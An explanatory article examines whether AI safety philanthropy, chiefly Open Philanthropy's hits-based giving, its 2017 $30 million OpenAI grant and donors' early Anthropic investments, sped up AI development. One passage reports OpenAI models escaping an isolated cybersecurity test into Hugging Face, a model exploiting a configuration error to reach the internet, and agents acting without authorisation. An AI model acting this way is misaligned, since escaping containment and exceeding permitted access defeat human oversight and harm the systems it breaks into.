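# AI safety grants and the charge that they sped up AI development

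## Hits-based giving and the charge against it

Since 2015 a small number of philanthropists who fear that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe have paid for research, policy work and training to prevent one. Critics say some of this money will make powerful AI arrive sooner, because it helped AI companies get started and trained people who then went to work for such companies. Most of the criticism concerns one grantmaker, Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025), and how its leaders think about failure. They have long expected many of their grants to fail. The charge is that a funder with this expectation comes to treat every failure as costing only the money, when some failures, here called harmful misses, leave the world worse off.

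### The funder

The money comes mostly from Cari Tuna, a former *Wall Street Journal* reporter, and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, who co-founded Facebook. Their foundation, Good Ventures, has no staff of its own (Stanford PACS, *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*). Open Philanthropy found and vetted the grants. It began as a partnership between Good Ventures and GiveWell, a charity evaluator, and became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell 2017). For most of its life it worked "primarily as outsourced staff for Good Ventures" (Coefficient Giving, *The Story Behind Our New Name*).

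In late 2025, Forbes India's *Change agents* put Moskovitz's personal fortune at $11 billion and the foundation's holdings at roughly $10 billion more. Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, reported that the organisation had given away $7 billion in total and was on track to give $2 billion in 2026. Much of this is unrelated to AI. Reid (2026), in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*, reported $4.5 billion in commitments to global health programmes over three years.

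Within AI safety, though, Coefficient Giving is by far the largest philanthropic funder. According to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, it committed $168 million to technical safety research, security and fieldbuilding (training and recruiting people for the field) in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and it expects to pass $1 billion in 2026. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest from the charitable funding platform Manifund, puts the 2025 figure at $409 million. Its amounts for all other funders that year add up to about $157 million, with Longview Philanthropy the largest at $60 million. Manifund warns that many of its numbers are best guesses and that some money is counted twice. Even allowing for large errors, Coefficient Giving decided where most of the field's philanthropic money went.

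That may not last. Manifund expects $250 million in 2026 from the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI. The seven co-founders of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, have promised to give away 80% of their equity, worth $112 billion at its stock market debut price, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*.

### The 2016 essay

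In April 2016, Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded both GiveWell and Open Philanthropy, wrote in *Hits-based giving* that Open Philanthropy would support work "more than 90% likely to fail" if the expected value was high enough. Expected value is the sum of the possible results, each weighted by its probability. His example compares a $1 million grant that would certainly prevent 500 premature deaths with another of the same size that has a 10% chance of preventing 5,000 and a 90% chance of accomplishing nothing. He counted the two as equally promising because a tenth of 5,000 is 500.

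Karnofsky called the example hypothetical and much simplified. Still, it assigns zero impact to a grant that fails, and a funder who used a negative number instead would rank the two grants differently. At least one reader applied the zero to real grants. *How many hits does hits-based giving get?*, a post on the forum of effective altruists (people who try to work out by evidence and argument how to do the most good), describes the policy as one in which "90% of grants have zero impact". Karnofsky had written only that the work might fail to reach its goals, which leaves open whether it might have other effects.

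Hits-based giving is modelled on venture capital, where a few enormous successes pay for many failures. Karnofsky pointed to *Black Swan Farming*, a 2012 essay by the start-up investor Paul Graham, and argued that philanthropists have even better reason to invest this way, since they need not make a profit or justify themselves to a wide audience. The comparison holds for the upside but is weaker for the downside, because an investor whose start-up fails loses only the stake, whereas a philanthropist's mistake can harm people who had no part in the grant, and their losses aren't limited to the amount granted.

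Karnofsky offered three historical hits. The Rockefeller Foundation paid for agricultural research that led to the Green Revolution, which many people credit with saving over a billion lives. Katharine McCormick was the sole funder of crucial early research on the contraceptive pill. Conservative donors spent years building a legal movement in the United States, with no way of predicting success, and changed the profession. Karnofsky admitted that survivorship bias might affect his list, though he thought the pool of comparable philanthropists was small enough to limit the problem. He also noted that he had picked the cases for the magnitude of their impact, "rather than on whether the impact was positive". The legal movement, for example, achieved what its donors wanted, but people disagree about whether the result was a great good or a great harm, so a grant can succeed by this standard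 and still do damage.

Karnofsky used the argument about hits to justify practices that would look reckless in many charities. Open Philanthropy would not require strong evidence before funding an idea, because gathering such evidence takes sustained, well-funded effort, and ideas that already have it have usually found other backers. It would side with some experts against others. It would take up controversial causes and accept that its written reasons would often not convince outsiders. It would also fund projects supported by its staff's friends and few others, as long as staff disclosed the ties to decision-makers and sought out the best counterarguments.

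Hits-based giving therefore depends heavily on individuals. Karnofsky wanted as few people as possible to set strategy, because he thought a compromise among many would probably be defensible but seldom extraordinary. In 2016 he and Tuna approved every grant, but the long-term plan was to let the best-informed staff member in each field make nearly all the decisions in it, and to support strong leaders with few or no conditions. Five months later, in *Evolution of my views on potential risks of advanced artificial intelligence*, Karnofsky (2016) repeated that hits-based philanthropy depends on many judgement calls and that his organisation gave major weight to the views of individual leaders and programme officers.

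The practice has since moved further that way. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it, and Coefficient Giving recently approved $10 million for a mathematicians' institute 12 days after the first conversation. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* tells applicants for a job on Coefficient Giving's AI teams that they would likely move more than $30 million in their first year.

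The 2016 essay discusses harm in two places. One of Karnofsky's working principles was to consider the worst plausible case, meaning how much damage a project could do if it were misguided. Staff were to use the answer to decide how cautiously to approach the project and how hard to look for objections. Near the end, he also warned against people so convinced of an unpopular idea that they deceive or coerce others for its sake. Hits-based giving, as he described it, therefore does take harm into account, contrary to the crudest version of the charge. But he didn't say how bad the worst case would have to be to rule out a grant, and he described no procedure for later identifying the grants that had done damage and weighing them against the hits.

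Karnofsky expected outsiders to see the best grants as overconfident bets, made on thin evidence from inside an intellectual bubble. A harmful grant looks the same from outside, so a funder that expects experts to object to its best ideas will find it harder to recognize when an objection is right. Karnofsky saw part of this problem, and wrote that there was "some real risk" that a funder who seemed underinformed actually was. His remedy was to study the issues harder and seek out people who disagreed. This is sensible, but the funder still decides whether it has studied enough.

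The organisation's leaders continued to describe its grants in these terms after 2016. In a June 2017 talk transcribed by Open Philanthropy (2017), Karnofsky described a lot of the organisation's work as hits-based. Alexander Berger, its chief executive, told Smith in 2026 that the early case for AI safety was "a low probability, but a really big outcome". His *2025 Letter from the CEO* (Coefficient Giving, 2026) gives an example of a successful bet, a $250,000 grant in 2019 to a side project of some students connected with Stanford. The project became MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers that now runs several cohorts a year of around 100 people and reports that over 80% of its alumni work full-time in the field.

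### Why an earlier arrival counts as a cost

An AI system's capabilities are what it can do, and capabilities work makes systems able to do more. Safety work is research, policy or training to reduce the risk that advanced AI causes great harm. Acceleration means that powerful AI arrives earlier than it otherwise would, the kind of effect that most people who fund a technology would welcome.

People who fear advanced AI see faster AI development as harmful because preparing for advanced AI takes time. Researchers have to work out how to control systems more capable than today's, legislatures have to pass laws, and new organisations have to hire. When it announced its new name, Coefficient Giving (2025) wrote of "a narrow window to implement technical and policy safeguards". Tuna told Forbes India that as AI development speeds up, "it might be hard for society and institutions to keep up".

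If something brings the date forward by a year, all of these people lose the final year of work, when the field would be largest. By its own figures, Coefficient Giving will commit more to AI safety in 2026 than in 2024 and 2025 combined.

The loss is probably smaller than that arithmetic suggests, because safety work partly depends on capabilities. Berger wrote in his 2025 letter that his staff saw in early 2025 that better AI was making experimental safety research more tractable, and that they more than tripled their technical safety giving, from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025. If those models had come later, some of the research would have too. Many people also see the delay itself as the loss, because it postpones whatever good AI will do.

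### Why safety work and capabilities work are hard to separate

A cautious funder can't always pay for safety research without also advancing AI development, because some research does both. Research that makes a language model follow instructions more reliably lowers the chance that the model will do something its users didn't want, and it also gives the company a better product to sell.

Measuring AI progress can likewise help both safety work and AI development. Open Philanthropy's grants database lists $4.1 million in 2025 for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks how fast AI is improving, and a further $70,000 to improve FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems for testing models. Both appear under the heading "Potential Risks from Advanced AI". Governments and safety researchers need to know what the models can do, but developers can use the same tests as targets and to see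 which of their methods work.

Safety grants can also speed up AI development through the people they train. Someone who has learned to find the faults in a model has learned much of what it takes to build one, and no grant agreement can stop that person from changing jobs. Some of this movement is deliberate, since Berger counts it as a success of MATS that its alumni make up a meaningful portion of the safety staff at some of the biggest companies. Those staff may well make their employers' models less dangerous, but they may also make the models easier to sell, or the company easier to trust and so to join. Whether a given grant produced more safety than acceleration can therefore only be estimated, even when it was labeled a safety grant.

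### Judging a grant before and after

Suppose a woman lends her car to a friend with a long record of careful driving, and he knocks down a cyclist. The loan was sensible ex ante, judged by what she could know when she handed over the keys, but it went badly ex post, judged by what happened afterwards. If she had known he was drunk, the loan would have been wrong ex ante even if he had driven home without an accident.

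How much difference the loan made depends on the counterfactual, or what would have happened if she had refused. If he would have made the same trip in his brother's car, her refusal would not have spared the cyclist. If he would have stayed at home instead, her refusal would have prevented the harm.

Karnofsky applied this reasoning to doing good. He was reluctant to fund a project that suited another funder, because Open Philanthropy might then be "moving only a little more quickly than the other funder" and so achieve little. The same reasoning applies to harm. If other donors would have provided the same money to an AI company within weeks, the money from a grant can have sped the company up by weeks at most, apart from any effect the funder's reputation had on attracting staff and further donors.

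The dispute centers on three cases. In 2017 Tuna and Moskovitz gave $30 million through their foundation to OpenAI's nonprofit. People with ties to safety funding founded or joined AI companies, among them Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* (Coefficient Giving is Transformer's main funder). In 2025 some of Epoch AI's staff left to found Mechanize, a company whose goal is to speed up the automation of work.

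## The 2017 grant to OpenAI

In March 2017 OpenAI was a nonprofit laboratory in San Francisco that Elon Musk, Sam Altman and others had founded 15 months earlier. It had approached Open Philanthropy about money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy proposed something broader. Open Philanthropy's staff visited OpenAI's office, spoke with its leaders, and consulted other AI laboratories, safety organisations and their own technical advisers. Open Philanthropy then granted OpenAI $30 million and received a seat on its board.

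### Terms and size

Open Philanthropy (2017) and Good Ventures published the same terms for the grant. OpenAI would receive $10 million a year for three years as general support, which it could spend on anything within its mission. Karnofsky, then Open Philanthropy's executive director, would join OpenAI's board and oversee its safety and governance work with one other director. None of the money was reserved for safety research, and most of OpenAI's work at the time was, in Open Philanthropy's words, on "advancing the state of the art in technical AI research".

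The grant was very large for the field. Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, counted it as larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. Seven months later Open Philanthropy recommended an eighth as much, $3.75 million, also over three years and as general support, for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an older AI safety nonprofit (Open Philanthropy, *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)*).

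### The reasons Open Philanthropy gave

Open Philanthropy wrote that the case for the grant "hinges on" its partnership with OpenAI, particularly the chance to influence how OpenAI approached safety and governance. It expected less benefit from OpenAI's use of the money. It thought general support for OpenAI was "likely beneficial on its own", but didn't set out a separate argument for that.

Open Philanthropy wanted to be close to one of the few organisations outside universities and government that were working explicitly toward transformative AI (AI that would change society about as much as the Industrial Revolution did), advancing the state of the art, and employing top researchers. It thought OpenAI and DeepMind, Google's London laboratory, fitted best. A third company, Vicarious, might also have qualified, but it published too little about its research for Open Philanthropy to be confident.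 OpenAI's strength in capabilities research was therefore part of the reason Open Philanthropy chose to fund it.

Open Philanthropy thought laboratories of this kind would be essential to AI safety. Researchers would need somewhere to do technical safety work, especially if industry overtook the universities. A leading laboratory that took the risks seriously would make AI safety more respectable, and so improve the career prospects of people who wanted to work on it elsewhere. If transformative AI began to look close, these laboratories would help shape the discussion of what governments should do. Open Philanthropy also hoped to learn more about AI research and get to know the leading people in the field, which it expected would improve its other grants.

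Karnofsky planned to visit OpenAI about once a week for all-hands and other meetings. He expected to argue for more alignment research (work on making AI systems do what people intend), "to the extent that there is promising work to be done". He also expected to push for intensive study of future policy problems and for high-quality basic research. He planned to put OpenAI in touch with groups that worried about AI risk, such as the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, which Open Philanthropy also funded.

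Open Philanthropy expected the amount to surprise readers, and gave several reasons for it. The first was the argument from hits-based giving. Second, it thought that if transformative AI came sooner than expected, within 20 years or perhaps earlier, OpenAI would fairly likely be "an extraordinarily important organization", with far more influence on events than groups that worked only on reducing risk. Third, it found planning more than ten years ahead very hard, and thought a close relationship with OpenAI would help it respond to many different situations, whereas any single line of safety research might turn out to be the wrong one. Finally, it was often reluctant to supply too much of one organisation's budget, but this worried it less with OpenAI, which had other significant sources of money, than with some of its smaller grantees.

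### Disagreements and risks

Open Philanthropy described a past disagreement with OpenAI about openness. At its launch OpenAI had emphasized distributing AI broadly. Open Philanthropy thought this might be a good way to reduce the risks, but that the opposite might also be true, for example if institutions had to keep major breakthroughs secret to prevent accidents or misuse. OpenAI had since published material more consistent with the second possibility, and Open Philanthropy was "no longer aware of any clear disagreements". It described OpenAI's leaders as "highly value-aligned with us", but said that the two organizations had started from different assumptions and that new disagreements wouldn't surprise it.

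Open Philanthropy did not name acceleration as a risk anywhere in its write-up of the grant, or ask whether $30 million of general support might bring powerful AI closer. The main text mentions two kinds of risk, unintended consequences of using AI and deliberate misuse. Otherwise, Open Philanthropy expected continuing progress in AI research to be good for society at large. It treated the early arrival of transformative AI as a possibility to prepare for, but not as something the grant could make more likely. In its planned reviews, it would ask whether OpenAI still seemed likely to make progress toward transformative AI, so a slowdown at OpenAI would presumably have counted against the partnership.

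Acceleration was not part of the public case for the grant, but people at Open Philanthropy may still have considered it. The grant page was a summary written by someone other than the grant's investigator, and OpenAI's staff reviewed it before publication. Open Philanthropy also warned that its full thinking on the size of the grant would be "prohibitively difficult" to communicate.

### Personal ties

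Near the end of the page, Open Philanthropy disclosed that two of its technical advisers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were also researchers at OpenAI. Both lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Earlier in the page, Open Philanthropy described "informal relationships" between the two staffs as an advantage because they would make communication easier.

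Open Philanthropy had relied "in large part" on its technical advisers when it chose OpenAI and DeepMind as the leading candidates, and it had also discussed the grant with advisers. It didn't say which advisers it had consulted, so readers can't tell whether Amodei and Christiano had a say in a grant to their own employer. Open Philanthropy did disclose their ties to the public, although Karnofsky had asked in his 2016 essay only that decision-makers know of such ties.

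### Karnofsky on the board

Most of what outsiders know about OpenAI's early board comes from tax filings and archived web pages, which Loeber pieced together in November 2023 in *A Timeline of the OpenAI Board*. The filing for 2017 lists six directors: Karnofsky, Musk, Altman, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and Chris Clark. Musk left in February 2018. OpenAI cited potential conflicts of interest, while journalists reported that the other leaders had rejected his attempt to take over. Later directors included Reid Hoffman, the founder of LinkedIn; Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of Quora; and Tasha McCauley. By the end of 2020, Karnofsky was one of eight directors.

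Karnofsky was on OpenAI's board in March 2019, when the nonprofit created a for-profit arm to raise money from investors. The board kept control of the new company, and Microsoft invested $1 billion later that year. Karnofsky stayed on the board after the grant's three years ended in 2020.

Karnofsky's departure from the board resulted from a split in the company. A group of researchers under Dario Amodei left because they doubted that OpenAI was on a path to develop AI safely, and founded Anthropic in 2021, according to NPR's *AI giant Anthropic files for an IPO that could break records* (2026). Some of them had first tried and failed to get the board to push Altman out, according to three people who spoke to the *New York Times*, whose report Willison quotes in *Before Altman’s Ouster, OpenAI’s Board Was Divided and Feuding*. Karnofsky was still a director at the time.

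Karnofsky's wife, Daniela Amodei, helped her brother start Anthropic. Karnofsky resigned from OpenAI's board in the autumn of 2021, citing the potential conflict of interest. According to Loeber, neither he nor OpenAI put out a press release, and the exact date is unknown. OpenAI took his name off its website sometime between October and November.

Helen Toner had joined the board on 8 September. She was a director at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and had earlier worked for Open Philanthropy. Loeber believed that Karnofsky's seat was permanent, and he inferred from this and from Toner's earlier job that Karnofsky had picked her to succeed him. A reader replied that the deal for the seat had covered only three years, so Karnofsky might have nominated Toner but couldn't have made the other directors accept her. The 2017 grant page gives no term for the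 seat. Loeber's inference is plausible, but he cites no document showing who chose her.

### November 2023

Three directors left in the first seven months of 2023: Hoffman; Shivon Zilis, who had joined by 2020; and Will Hurd, a former congressman who was running for president. The board replaced none of them, which left Altman, Brockman, Sutskever, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner. Willison gathered from the *New York Times* report that board members had been fighting for more than a year, partly over who should fill the empty seats.

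On 17 November the last four of these dismissed Altman as chief executive and director, and removed Brockman as chairman. A few weeks later Toner told the *Wall Street Journal* that the reason was a lack of trust, not AI safety, as Fortune (2023) reported. She said the aim was to make OpenAI "more able to achieve its mission". In an interview the following May she accused Altman of repeated dishonesty, according to Hetzner (2024).

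More detail came out in 2026, when Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI went to trial. Toner testified that the directors had learned of ChatGPT's launch from social media, and that she was used to the board not knowing about major developments, the Daily Journal reported. McCauley testified that "smaller interactions gave me real doubt" about whether she could trust Altman, according to Courthouse News. Sutskever had been thinking about his concerns for roughly a year before the vote, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Toner also told the court that OpenAI had made safety less of a priority after it added a for-profit arm. This is compatible with what she said in 2023, since a director can hold that view and still vote to dismiss a chief executive over honesty.

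Altman's dismissal lasted five days. Hundreds of employees threatened to leave for Microsoft unless he came back. Sutskever later testified that over the weekend the directors discussed a merger with Anthropic, which he opposed. Altman then returned as chief executive, and Sutskever, McCauley and Toner gave up their board seats. Altman rejoined the board in March 2024, after an outside investigation concluded that his conduct did not require his removal.

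People disagree about how far any of this was Open Philanthropy's doing. The day after the dismissal, Loeber objected that Toner and McCauley both sat on the advisory board of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group funded mostly by Open Philanthropy, and he doubted that their votes were independent. But he didn't accuse anyone of acting improperly. The reader who had corrected him about the seat thought Open Philanthropy had been a bystander. Toner was the last remaining director who had worked for Open Philanthropy, and she left the board a little over six and a half years after the grant.

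### The board since then

Bret Taylor, a technology executive, took over as chair and still held the post when he testified in Musk's lawsuit, which Axios covered in *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). Christiano, who was named in the 2017 disclosures, left OpenAI in 2021 and then founded the Alignment Research Center. In September 2026 he joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit and its Safety and Security Committee. That committee has the final say on whether OpenAI releases a new model, according to a Ukrainian report, *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* (Сизов, 2026).

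Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, wrote that neither OpenAI nor the rest of the industry was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. His subjective estimate of that risk was 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. He was joining because he believed OpenAI could reduce the danger considerably "if OpenAI rises to the occasion", and he asked readers not to read his decision as endorsing its safety practices. Open Philanthropy had made a similar argument for putting Karnofsky on the board in 2017, though it was far more hopeful about the company.

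### From nonprofit to trillion-dollar company

OpenAI completed its conversion in October 2025, when its business became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose along with shareholders' interests. The original nonprofit, which received Open Philanthropy's money, is now the OpenAI Foundation. Its mission is still to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people) benefits all of humanity, and it lists medical research and "AI resilience" among its first programmes.

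Musk had sued in 2024, accusing Altman, Brockman, OpenAI and Microsoft of betraying the nonprofit mission. At the trial he asked the court to award tens of billions of dollars in damages, reverse the conversion and remove Altman and Brockman from their posts, according to Bloomberg Government. OpenAI replied that he mainly wanted to harm a competitor of his AI company, xAI.

In June 2026 OpenAI, then valued at $852 billion, announced that it had filed confidentially to go public (CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*). Altman has since ruled out a listing this year as "ill-advised" because of concerns about AI safety, NPR reported. By November OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). Reuters' *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026) relayed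 a report in The Information that OpenAI may burn that amount this year. At that rate the $30 million grant would last about six hours, though OpenAI was far smaller when it received the money.

OpenAI has spent much of the past six months dealing with models that went beyond what it had authorized. In July two models, one still in development, escaped from an isolated cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. In August OpenAI disclosed a two-week pause in training, according to Profile's *OpenAI на 2 недели приостановила обучение мощных моделей по соображениям безопасности*. In September a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models and resumed on 1 October with internet access blocked, The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*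 (2026) reported. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorized activity by its agents. It also shelved a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which wasn't good enough at "staying within scope and authorization", and released GPT-6.2 Astra instead on 17 November, according to Bloomberg. GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model OpenAI has released that meets the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement, according to OpenAI safety documentation quoted in Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. On 30 November, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman proposed limits on how capable superintelligence should become relative to people and wrote that it was "imperative to continue building smarter AI".

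## People with ties to safety funding who founded or joined AI companies

Seven people left OpenAI to found Anthropic in 2021, the year after Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI ran out. One of them had advised Open Philanthropy, another had received a small research grant from it, and a third was married to its co-founder. Two prominent donors to AI safety bought shares in Anthropic's first funding round. These facts are evidence of quite different things, though critics can cite any of them to argue that safety funders helped create a leading AI company.

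### Four kinds of tie

The simplest tie is a grant to a person. The funder picks someone and pays for their work, so it makes sense to ask what that person would have done without the money.

A grant to an employer or a training programme reaches many people. The funder chooses few of them individually, and each benefits from only a fraction of the money.

Advisory and family ties may involve no money, and advisers often influence the funder rather than the reverse, because they help decide what it does. Such ties give outsiders a reason to doubt a funder's impartiality, but they don't show that the funder made a company possible.

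The fourth tie is that someone who gives to safety work also buys shares in an AI company, as a private investment and not as philanthropy. Of the four ties, only this one put money directly into Anthropic.

### Anthropic's founders

The closest example of a grant to a founder is one for research by Jared Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer. Open Philanthropy recommended $55,000 to Johns Hopkins University for Kaplan and another professor, Brice Ménard, to do early research on the principles behind how neural networks train and perform. It classed the grant under potential risks from advanced AI. A critic could fairly object that anyone building a large model would also want to know those principles. But the grant was less than 0.05% of what Anthropic raised in its first round, and Kaplan had been a professor at Johns Hopkins since 2012, according to Mint's *Meet the five Anthropic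 co-founders*.

Open Philanthropy also asked Kaplan for advice. In one conversation, they discussed how to encourage physicists to work on AI, particularly on reducing its risks. They talked about holding a conference, offering research grants and starting a summer programme for undergraduates. Open Philanthropy's *Professor Jared Kaplan, Professor of Physics, Johns Hopkins University* (2020) records another conversation, about how much computing power it might take to match the human brain. Kaplan discussed Landauer's principle, which sets a minimum for the energy needed to erase a piece of information. Neither conversation gave him the means to start a company, but the first suggests that Open Philanthropy was thinking about bringing more scientists into AI research, where they could later choose to work on capabilities.

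Dario Amodei had a closer tie to Open Philanthropy, as one of its technical advisers, and his sister Daniela's tie was her marriage to Karnofsky. Chris Olah, another founder, received $100,000 at age 19 for independent research on neural networks, Mint reported. The grant came from the Thiel Foundation's general fellowship for young people and had nothing to do with AI safety.

By far the largest grant connected with the founders is the $30 million to OpenAI, their employer. Olah joined OpenAI in 2018, and Tom Brown returned the same year to lead research engineering, so both worked there while the grant was running. The grant was for general support, which can cover salaries, so some of it may have paid theirs. But both could have worked elsewhere. Olah had spent three years at Google Brain, one of Google's AI research groups, and Brown had come from DeepMind.

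Some of the founders were also interested in this kind of philanthropy before Open Philanthropy existed. Kaplan recalls that when he and Dario Amodei were doctoral students, they spent a drive to an academic fellowship event discussing which charitable causes could do the most good, KSL reported. People who already thought this way would probably have met the funders of AI safety eventually, so their friendships with those funders are weak evidence that the funders steered their careers.

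### The first investors

The investments are a stronger basis for the charge. Anthropic raised $124 million in its first round, which it said was led by Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and one of the main private donors to AI safety. The other investors included Moskovitz, James McClave, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and the Center for Emerging Risk Research, a nonprofit funder. Anthropic didn't announce the individual amounts, so it's hard to say how much the round depended on Moskovitz.

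Anthropic was valued at $461 million in that round, according to Singh in *Anthropic's $1.33 trillion IPO puts early investors in line for gains*. The investors would have received 27% of the company if that valuation included their own money, or 21% if it didn't.

These were investments, since Moskovitz bought shares in Anthropic and stood to gain from its growth. Open Philanthropy's $30 million had been a gift to a nonprofit, and nobody at Open Philanthropy would grow richer if OpenAI prospered. Moskovitz also invested outside Open Philanthropy's grantmaking, so no grant page gave reasons and disclosures like the one for OpenAI. The difference matters little for the question of acceleration, because a start-up can hire researchers and rent computers with either kind of money, but it matters more for the donor's motives and for what outsiders can check.

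Anthropic's second round, in 2022, raised $580 million at a valuation of $3 billion, Singh reported. Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and also funded work on AI risk, led the round. FTX put in $500 million, according to Fortune (2025), four times the whole first round. Tallinn and the Center for Emerging Risk Research invested again, but Anthropic did not name Moskovitz among the investors this time. After FTX collapsed, its stake was sold for $884 million to help repay customers. The claim that "safety money" was responsible for Anthropic's early growth therefore applies mainly to Bankman-Fried, whose fortune had no connection with Open Philanthropy's.

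No venture-capital firm led a funding round for Anthropic until 2023. According to The Business Times' *Anthropic IPO to drive blockbuster gains for Iconiq, Spark, GIC*, Venky Ganesan, a partner at Menlo Ventures, which first invested that year, recalled that "almost nobody wanted to invest". If that was also true in 2021, Tallinn and Moskovitz would have been hard to replace. But Ganesan was describing a later round, and he told the story to show that contrarian investing pays. Anthropic's founders, who had just left OpenAI over how AI should be built, may also have preferred individual investors who shared their worries to firms that mainly wanted a return.

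Moskovitz and Tuna transferred their Anthropic stake to a nonprofit in 2025 to avoid benefiting from it personally, a spokesperson told the *New York Times*, according to KSL. The spokesperson did not identify the nonprofit. Fortune's *Meet the millennial Meta cofounder and ex-journalist wife* (2025) valued the stake at $500 million and described the recipient as a vehicle for reinvesting the returns. Anthropic was worth $183 billion in late 2025 and $1.5 trillion when it went public a year later. If the $500 million figure reflected the $183 billion valuation, and the nonprofit has kept the shares, they are now worth more than $3 billion, even allowing for the new shares Anthropic has issued since.

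The transfer addresses the couple's private gain only from 2025 onward. For about four years before that, the main donors behind the largest AI safety funder stood to profit from one of the companies whose products that funder worried about. If the nonprofit spends its returns on the couple's causes, those causes will still receive more money when Anthropic does well.

### Karnofsky's move to Anthropic

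Karnofsky joined Anthropic in 2025. He already had an interest in its success through his wife, who holds about 241 million shares. Those shares were worth roughly $20 billion when the company went public at $83 a share, though she has pledged most of them to charity.

In July 2025, Karnofsky discussed his move to Anthropic with Robert Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice. Karnofsky said he wasn't a neutral party. He said much of what a nonprofit can offer is its independence from AI companies, but people would rightly not see him as independent wherever he worked. He would therefore face many of the disadvantages of working at Anthropic even if he worked elsewhere. He did not think everyone who cared about AI safety should work there, and said he had been unsure a few years earlier whether a company could compete at the frontier and put safety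 first.

This account of his choice is reasonable, but it also means that he couldn't have been seen as neutral about Anthropic during his last years at Open Philanthropy. His move is weak evidence about whether grants supply AI companies with staff, since no grant sent him there and his marriage explains a good part of it. It does show how few people were central to both the funder and the company.

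Coefficient Giving also competes with AI companies for staff. Berger wrote in his 2025 letter that some of the people it tries to hire think safety work at a big AI company would do about as much good as grantmaking. They could earn millions of dollars a year there.

### Where the trainees go

If safety funding supplies AI companies with workers, the training programmes probably matter more than a handful of founders, because they train far more people. MATS had five fellows and no permanent full-time staff in its first cohort. It now admits 4% to 7% of applicants.

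The figure of over 80% of alumni working full-time in the field comes from MATS, not from an independent audit. Both MATS and Coefficient Giving have an interest in a high number, and Berger disclosed in a footnote that his wife had joined MATS in December as a research manager, though none of this makes the figure wrong.

The 80% figure depends on what counts as a safety job. Berger's account of it includes alumni on the safety staff of some of the biggest AI companies, so the count is based on role rather than employer. Suppose an alumna at an AI company trains a model to refuse dangerous requests and to follow its users' instructions more closely. Her employer would call this safety work. A critic who thinks the company should not exist would count her as a loss to safety, and a critic who looks at tasks might count half her week as safety work. Karnofsky told Wiblin that some people work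 on capabilities because they care about safety, and expect a safety-minded company to have more influence if its models are good. If alumni classify their own jobs, these people could call theirs either safety or capabilities work.

The 80% figure also comes with no breakdown of what the other participants did. In a cohort of 100, up to 20 people might be building more capable models, finishing doctorates, looking for work or doing something unrelated to AI. The share in capabilities jobs matters more to the charge of acceleration than the share in safety jobs, but a success rate of 80% implies only an upper limit of 20% for the capabilities share. That limit would be higher if some of the jobs in the 80% turned out to advance capabilities. Even an exact count wouldn't settle how much the programme had caused, since applicants good enough to pass such strict selection might have found jobs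 at AI companies without it.

Career advisers face the same difficulty when they list jobs at AI companies. The case for listing a security or alignment job is that the work reduces risk whoever the employer is, and that someone less careful might otherwise take the job. On this view, an adviser can recommend a job without approving of the company. Critics reply that a listing makes the company look respectable to people who might otherwise have refused to work there. They can add that new employees may change teams after a year, and that the company benefits from having good safety staff even if it ignores their advice.

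In his interview, Karnofsky argued that for many people, a job at a company like Anthropic would be the best way to make advanced AI go well, though he allowed that outside groups could do as much good. Wiblin raised the worry that Anthropic's efforts to keep up encourage other companies to race, which might cancel out the value of its safety research. Much of the dispute over job listings depends on whether that worry is right. An adviser who shares it has little reason to list even an excellent safety job at Anthropic, while one who thinks the company makes the industry safer might also list some of its non-safety jobs.

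### AI fortunes as a source of safety funding

Some of the wealth these companies have created is now pledged to philanthropy. The pledges by Anthropic's founders were worth $37.8 billion when Transformer first wrote about them, and about three times as much at the price of the company's stock market debut.

Anthropic and its employees may give up to $156 billion to charity, according to a TechCrunch estimate cited in UA.News' *Anthropic's IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity*. About $80 billion of that is the 5% of Anthropic's shares set aside for its Public Benefit Fund. Employees may have pledged another $23 billion, and Anthropic would add some $53 billion by matching their donations, with three shares for each one given by longer-serving staff and one for each given by newer staff. Anthropic says that roughly a fifth of its shares will serve public purposes, including the founders'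 pledges, according to The New Indian Express' *From Carnegie to Claude*.

Much of this money won't go to AI safety, and little of it has arrived. Many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until next spring, and the total depends on the share price and on whether they keep their promises. The Public Benefit Fund's first commitment was $200 million to study how AI affects workers. TechCrunch's interviews suggest that employees will favour AI safety groups and organisations linked to effective altruism, whose other main causes include global health and animal welfare.

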